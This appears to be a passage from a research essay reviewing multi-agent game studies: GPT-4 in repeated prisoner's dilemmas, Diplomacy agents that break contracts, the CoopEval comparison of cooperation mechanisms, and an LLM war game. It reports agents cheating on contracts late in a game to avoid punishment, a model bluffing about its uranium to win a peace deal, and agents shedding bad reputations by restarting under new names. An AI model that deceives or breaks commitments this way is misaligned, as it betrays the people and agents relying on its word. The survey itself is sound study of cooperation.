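Earlier evidence suggested the opposite problem. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma without messages. Its scripted opponent defected once and then cooperated in every later round, but GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after the defection. Changing the labels, the order of the options and the cover story made little difference.

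GPT-4 gained by continuing to defect after the other player had defected once, because defecting against a cooperative player scored 10 and cooperating scored 8. The number of rounds was also known in advance, so backward induction favoured defection anyway. When the researchers told GPT-4 beforehand that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it defected throughout, which looks more like an attempt to maximise its score than retaliation. But if two agents both behaved this way, each would get 5 per round instead of 8 after a single defection.

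GPT-4 became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes. In an earlier version of the paper, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) report that it started cooperating again in the third round. An agent could offer the same excuse in a message, such as "our patrol crossed the river by accident". But the researchers gave GPT-4 the excuse as a fact, whereas a neighbour that had raided on purpose would also claim it was an accident.

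A concession is more convincing because the agent making it gives something up. In a market game from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents do best together if each produces 3.75 units, but either gains by producing more. When the researchers raised one agent's output to 5.625, the other retaliated by producing 5. When they then cut the offender's output to 2.5, the other agent returned to 3.75. The researchers call this cut an apology, but it resembles the compensation plan for the border, where the raider holds back for a round and accepts a loss. This is a single demonstration, and the researchers scripted the offender's moves.

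### Shunning and punishing in Diplomacy

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, tested what it takes to stop agents from gaining by breaking agreements. Their agents were not language models. They used neural networks, trained first on human games and then by trial and error, to suggest moves and estimate each player's chance of winning. The agents exchanged formal contracts rather than chat messages, and each contract covered only the next turn.

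One kind of contract, the peace contract, was close to a border promise. Neither player could enter a province the other occupied, enter or hold a supply centre the other owned, or help anyone else do so. The contract took effect if both players proposed it. Each agent decided whether to propose it by simulating the next turn with and without the contract and comparing its chances of winning. In a second version of the game, two players could instead agree on the exact orders for all their units.

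When the rules enforced contracts, agents that could negotiate won more often than silent ones, and agreeing on a joint plan helped much more than promising to leave each other alone. Negotiating agents won up to 1.56 times as often as silent ones with peace contracts, and up to 2.49 times as often with contracts that specified exact orders.

The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. The more sophisticated kind signed contracts as usual, worked out its best move assuming its partners would keep their word, and broke the contract whenever it gained by doing so. It won two to three times as often as the agents that always kept their contracts. Those agents had no way to respond, so they went on signing contracts with players that had already cheated them.

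Two changes gave the honest agents a defence. Some stopped making contracts with any player that had broken one with them, which greatly reduced the advantage of cheating and in some groups removed it. Others punished the cheat for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximised their own chance of winning minus the cheat's. For example, a punisher would prefer a move that left it with a 17% chance of winning and the cheat with 10% to one that left both with 20%. When punishers were in the majority, cheats won less often than punishers did.

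### Why the trained cheat waited

A cheating agent that breaks every contract at the first small gain draws early punishment. Kramár and colleagues therefore tuned a cheating agent to play against six punishers. It kept all its contracts until the immediate gain from a breach was above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate was below another. The researchers searched for the pair of thresholds with which it won most often.

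The best version kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of its contracts for exact orders. In the games where it broke a peace contract, it did so on average in turn 82 of 101. For exact orders, the average was turn 93 of 110. Players punish a breach until the game ends, so an early breach brings many turns of punishment from players that are still strong. A late breach brings fewer, and the victims may be too weak to do much. This is a milder form of the known-last-round problem, because players can see the end of a Diplomacy game approaching but don't know exactly when it will come.

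A player that keeps 99.7% of its contracts can still do serious damage, because each contract covers a single turn and the player can keep hundreds before breaking the one that matters. The trained cheat won about 53% of the games in which it broke a contract, compared with the roughly 14% expected for each of seven equal players. It presumably chose to break contracts in games it was already winning, so the breaches did not cause all of those wins.

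Punishment left almost nothing to gain from cheating. Across all games, the cheating agent won only 1.7% more often than the punishers with peace contracts and 1.0% more often with exact orders. The researchers ran over 40,000 games for each pair of thresholds, but at 40,000 games the margin of error on such a comparison would be nearly 3%, so this advantage may not be real.

Cooperation enforced by punishment may not last, though, because punishing also hurts the punisher. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, warn that agents may stop punishing, or start breaking contracts themselves, and that this could gradually erode cooperation. They suggest that repeated games or reputation systems could further support it.

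The formal contracts also made every breach obvious. Language-model agents negotiate in ordinary language, so their promises can be ambiguous. For example, "I have no interests in Scandinavia" might or might not rule out moving a fleet to its coast.

A clearer contract would not be enough on its own either. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language-model agents broke their contracts when it was convenient. Prohibiting breaches in the prompt, or giving agents an incentive to comply through repeated dealings, made breaches less common but often left the agents with substantially lower payoffs. The agents also negotiated worse than a simple rule that made gradual concessions. Although they could write contracts in ordinary language, they rarely specified what should happen if circumstances changed.

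### Four ways to support cooperation

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several remedies on the same six language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which each player gains by letting the others down. Two of the remedies rely on the players' own responses:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with 80% probability after each round, and can see the last three rounds.
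- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but can see a new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they can also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.

The other two commit the players in advance:

- **Mediator:** players can let a third party choose their moves by a plan that everybody has seen.
- **Contract:** players agree on payments to each other that depend on their moves, and the game enforces them.

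In the raid table, a contract could work like the fine described earlier, except that the raider would pay its victim. With a payment of 4 points, a one-sided raid would leave each side with 4, and respecting the border would again be the better move whatever the neighbour did. A mediator could choose moves for agents that delegate to it. It would respect the border if both agents delegated, and raid if only one did. An agent that didn't delegate while its neighbour did would then get at most 1 point, compared with 5 for delegating.

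In the next table, 0 is the payoff if everybody defects and 1 is the payoff if everybody cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually replace worse-scoring ones.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
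| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these mechanisms if the game is likely enough to continue, although the simpler reputation system meets a weaker standard. The differences in score therefore come from how well the models used the mechanisms. They did best with contracts. Once a good contract is in force, an agent doesn't have to guess whether its neighbour will retaliate or forgive. Repetition and mediators both scored far above play without any mechanism, but their averages are too uncertain to rank them.

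Once selection favours the stronger models, repetition works nearly as well as enforcement. Much of the shortfall under repetition therefore came from weaker models. Neighbours that play well may be able to keep the peace through retaliation alone, at least if each can see every raid and the game has no known end.

The poor result for reputation is more troubling for a region with many borders. Models usually defected against a partner that had defected in the previous round, as a reputation system requires. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, which gives agents little reason to build a good reputation. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that people can start and shut down AI agents at will, so an agent may have no stable reputation to lose. A cheat could return under a new name to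 escape its bad record and, if partners favor newcomers, would also get better treatment than a proven cooperator.

Contracts also led to unequal scores. The version of Gemini that answered without reasoning first scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have got if everyone had simply cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. Payments between players can produce this kind of gap, and the researchers describe Claude as sometimes overly nice. An enforced treaty can therefore prevent fighting but still make one side pay too much.

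None of the four mechanisms consists of messages alone, so the study does not show how much enforcement adds to talk. The agents did communicate in one sense, since each proposed a contract or a mediator and then voted on the proposals. Having the agents negotiate the same terms without enforcement would provide the missing comparison.

### Binding peace that nobody wanted

In most of the games in CoopEval, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and all the players accepted the winning contract even more often. In the two-player war game of *Age of LLM*, the rules also enforced ceasefires and peace, but players accepted only three of 46 ceasefire offers and one of 14 peace offers.

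The scoring explains most of the refusals of peace. A win is worth 3 points, a loss 0, and peace gives each side 1, so a player should accept peace only if it thinks its chance of winning is below one third. If one side must win and both agree on the odds, their chances add up to 100% and cannot both be below a third. In Fearon's model, war destroys value, so there is a range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Here no such deal exists, because fighting yields 3 points in total and peace only 2.

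Mutual destruction gives both players nothing. If both thought it had more than a one-third chance of happening, fighting would be worth less than 2 points in total, and peace could suit both. But mutual destruction never happened in the 54 matches.

The one accepted peace offer involved a bluff. DeepSeek V4 Pro offered GLM 5.2 a draw and claimed to have the 25 units of uranium needed to launch a nuclear bomb, when it had 24. GLM, which had 11, believed the threat and accepted. This is a rare case of a free message leading to a binding peace, but DeepSeek may have made a mistake by offering the draw, because it had a working missile silo and needed only one more unit for a launch that would probably have won the match.

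Ceasefires blocked ordinary attacks for three turns, but a side could still launch a nuclear weapon by spending 6 extra uranium. Nuclear launches decided 46 of the 54 matches. A ceasefire also protected the enemy's silo from tanks while the enemy saved up for a launch. The paper suggests that models refused ceasefires because of this danger. That is possible, but in a contest with one winner, a ceasefire that helps one side usually hurts the other, so one of them would have reason to refuse even a ceasefire that banned nuclear launches.

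Players could also demand surrender. A player that accepted got half a point and the side making the demand got the full 3, so accepting was better than fighting on for a player whose chance of winning was below one sixth. This was the only deal that could clearly suit both sides, yet players accepted only 3 of 59 demands. Some may have misjudged their chances, since each could see only part of the map and neither knew how much uranium the other had.

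Enforcement can remove the fear that a neighbour will break a deal, but both sides must first prefer the deal to fighting, so these refusals do not mean that language models dislike binding agreements. In the river-or-ridge game, both agents would prefer a deal, because either border gives each of them more than a clash does.

The agents would still have to choose between the two lines, and enforcement could make that harder by making a deal last longer. Fearon argued that the longer a deal lasts, the more each side gains by holding out. CoopEval avoided such a deadlock by having agents vote on the proposals and breaking ties at random. If each agent voted only for its own line, the random tie-break would determine the border, much like the coin toss that Farrell and Rabin described.
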